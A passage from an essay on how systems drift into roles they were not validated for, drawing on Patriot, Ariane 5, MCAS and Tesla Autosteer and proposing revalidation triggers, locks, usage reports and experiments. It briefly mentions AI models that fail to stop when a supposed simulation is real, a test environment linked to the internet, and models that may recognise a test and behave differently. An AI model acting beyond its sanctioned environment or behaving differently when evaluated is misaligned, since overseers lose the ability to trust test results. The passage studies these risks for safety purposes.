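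Repairs to a language model are also harder to check. Investigators reproduced the Ariane failure, and GAO checked the Army's correction to Patriot by repeating the key calculations. A language model can respond differently each time it gets the same task, so one clean rerun is weak evidence that a repair worked. Retraining the model to fix one fault may also change its behaviour elsewhere.

A general-purpose AI model has one possible advantage over Patriot's software, which could not have worked out that it was in a kind of war it was not designed for. The model can read a log or a web address and infer that a supposed simulation is real. Developers could train models to stop and ask when the evidence conflicts with their instructions, but Anthropic's incidents show that developers cannot yet rely on models to do so.

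### Triggers for revalidation

The most direct remedy is a list of changes that always require revalidation, however small they seem to the people making them. The Pentagon's directive and the FDA's device rules have such lists, but the lists depend on words like "substantially" and "major". The five cases suggest more specific triggers.

| Trigger | Where it applied | Example for the inspection drone |
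|---|---|---|
| A quantity goes outside its tested range | Patriot's running time, Ariane 5's horizontal speed | Flights last longer than any in the trials |
| Software gets more authority | MCAS going from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees | The drone may fly closer to walls |
| Software needs fewer conditions before it acts | MCAS no longer needing a high g-force | One warning, not two, starts an automatic landing |
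| People use the system where its designers did not intend | Autosteer away from controlled-access highways | The first flight over a street |
| A person does less, or pays less attention | Drivers who stopped watching the road | One pilot supervises three drones |
| The system can reach something new | The test environment's link to the internet | The drone can send repair orders |

The first three triggers can be applied without judging whether a change is important. Boeing could have argued about whether the new MCAS was a "major" change, but not about whether the limit on its stabilizer movement had risen from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The list also has to cover inputs, so that a review of MCAS includes the sensor that activates it.

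Triggers work best when someone has to make a decision, as Boeing's managers did. They do little when a driver turns on Autosteer in a city, or when commanders improvise a new setting in wartime, as they did with Patriot in 2003. A trigger also leads only to a review, and that review may be poor. Ariane 5 went through many reviews, and the reviewers must have known that the rocket was new.

A regulator can treat the launch of a service as a trigger for review. On 3 September 2026, the day Tesla put its driverless Cybercab into commercial service, NHTSA opened an audit of how the company had certified the car, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The audit will look at Tesla's process and data, including its reasons for treating some safety standards as inapplicable. NHTSA acted much earlier than if it had waited for crashes, though passengers were already riding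 in the cars.

### Technical locks and usage reports

A technical lock stops a system from working outside its approved role. Tesla could use the car's map to block Autosteer except on suitable highways, and a laboratory could physically disconnect its test computers from the internet. A lock acts immediately and does not depend on anyone admitting that the role has changed.

As with the fallbacks in runtime assurance, though, stopping can cause harm. Ariane 5's guidance computer had something close to a lock, since it detected a number outside its range and shut down. If it had kept sending a rough estimate of the rocket's position and direction, the rocket might have survived, and the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended that sensors always keep sending their best available data. A Patriot battery that switched itself off after 20 hours might likewise do so as a Scud arrived. Warning the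 crew after eight hours to restart at the next quiet moment would have been safer.

A lock also works only if someone knows the limit in advance. Usage reports can reveal limits and uses that nobody expected. The Army learned about the drift from data recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their Patriots. US commanders had recorders too but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

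Reports help only if someone acts on them quickly. The Army had the Israeli data 14 days before the attack but did not do the one-line calculation and then tell crews to restart every few hours. It would help to have software that checks each day's use against the approved limits and alerts the operator and the manufacturer.

Most reporting rules for cars cover crashes, not how people use them. Mandatory crash reports prompted NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, but by then people had already crashed. A monthly count of miles driven with Autosteer on, by type of road, would show a change of role before anyone was hurt. Drivers may object to the loss of privacy, although the manufacturer could report totals without revealing where any individual car went.

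A lock could prevent the inspection drone from flying unsupervised over streets, and a usage report could flag its first supervised flight there. Neither would reveal that the owner had stopped sending masons to check the drone's crack reports. A trigger in the owner's procedures might reveal this by requiring approval before anyone reopened a pavement based only on the drone's reports.

### Counting the changes that nobody notices

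The five cases cannot show how often people miss a change of role, since investigators studied them because something had gone wrong. Successful changes, such as letting twin-engine airliners fly further from airports, do not lead to accident inquiries. If people overlooked 50 changes as serious as these, five disasters would mean that one in ten ended in disaster, but if they overlooked 50,000, the rate would be one in 10,000.

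Inquiries can also make ordinary behaviour look like a cause. Investigators found hidden assumptions behind the Ariane 5 failure, but if most successful rockets have as many, those assumptions do not explain much about why it failed. To learn which warning signs matter, researchers would have to examine failed projects alongside similar ones that did not fail, without knowing which were which.

A public register of role changes would provide some of the missing figures, though it would miss changes that nobody noticed. Each entry would give the date the new role began, the date someone noticed, how they noticed, and whether the change caused harm. Companies would need protection from blame when they report harmless cases, as pilots have under some confidential reporting schemes.

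Researchers could avoid that gap by planting changes in a simulator. They could secretly alter the drone's mission, its pilot's duties or its network connection, then record whether a trigger, a lock or a usage report caught the change before the simulated harm. About 32 planted changes for each remedy would usually be enough to distinguish a remedy that catches 90 per cent of them from one that catches 60 per cent. The researchers would also need to count false alarms, because a remedy could catch every change by stopping every flight.

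Tesla could run a larger test on real roads by blocking Autosteer off highways in a random half of its cars and keeping the present checks in the rest. If drivers often use Autosteer on other roads, the difference in misuse would be clear within weeks. A difference in deaths would take much longer to see, because NHTSA found only 13 fatal crashes linked to misuse in an investigation of almost three years.

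Developers could test a general-purpose model in an environment they have checked is sealed, by telling it that it is in a simulation and then planting evidence that its surroundings are real. They would count how often it stops and asks, and how often it stops when the evidence is harmless. Some models may realise that the evidence is part of a test, so developers would still need to check a good result against records of real use.
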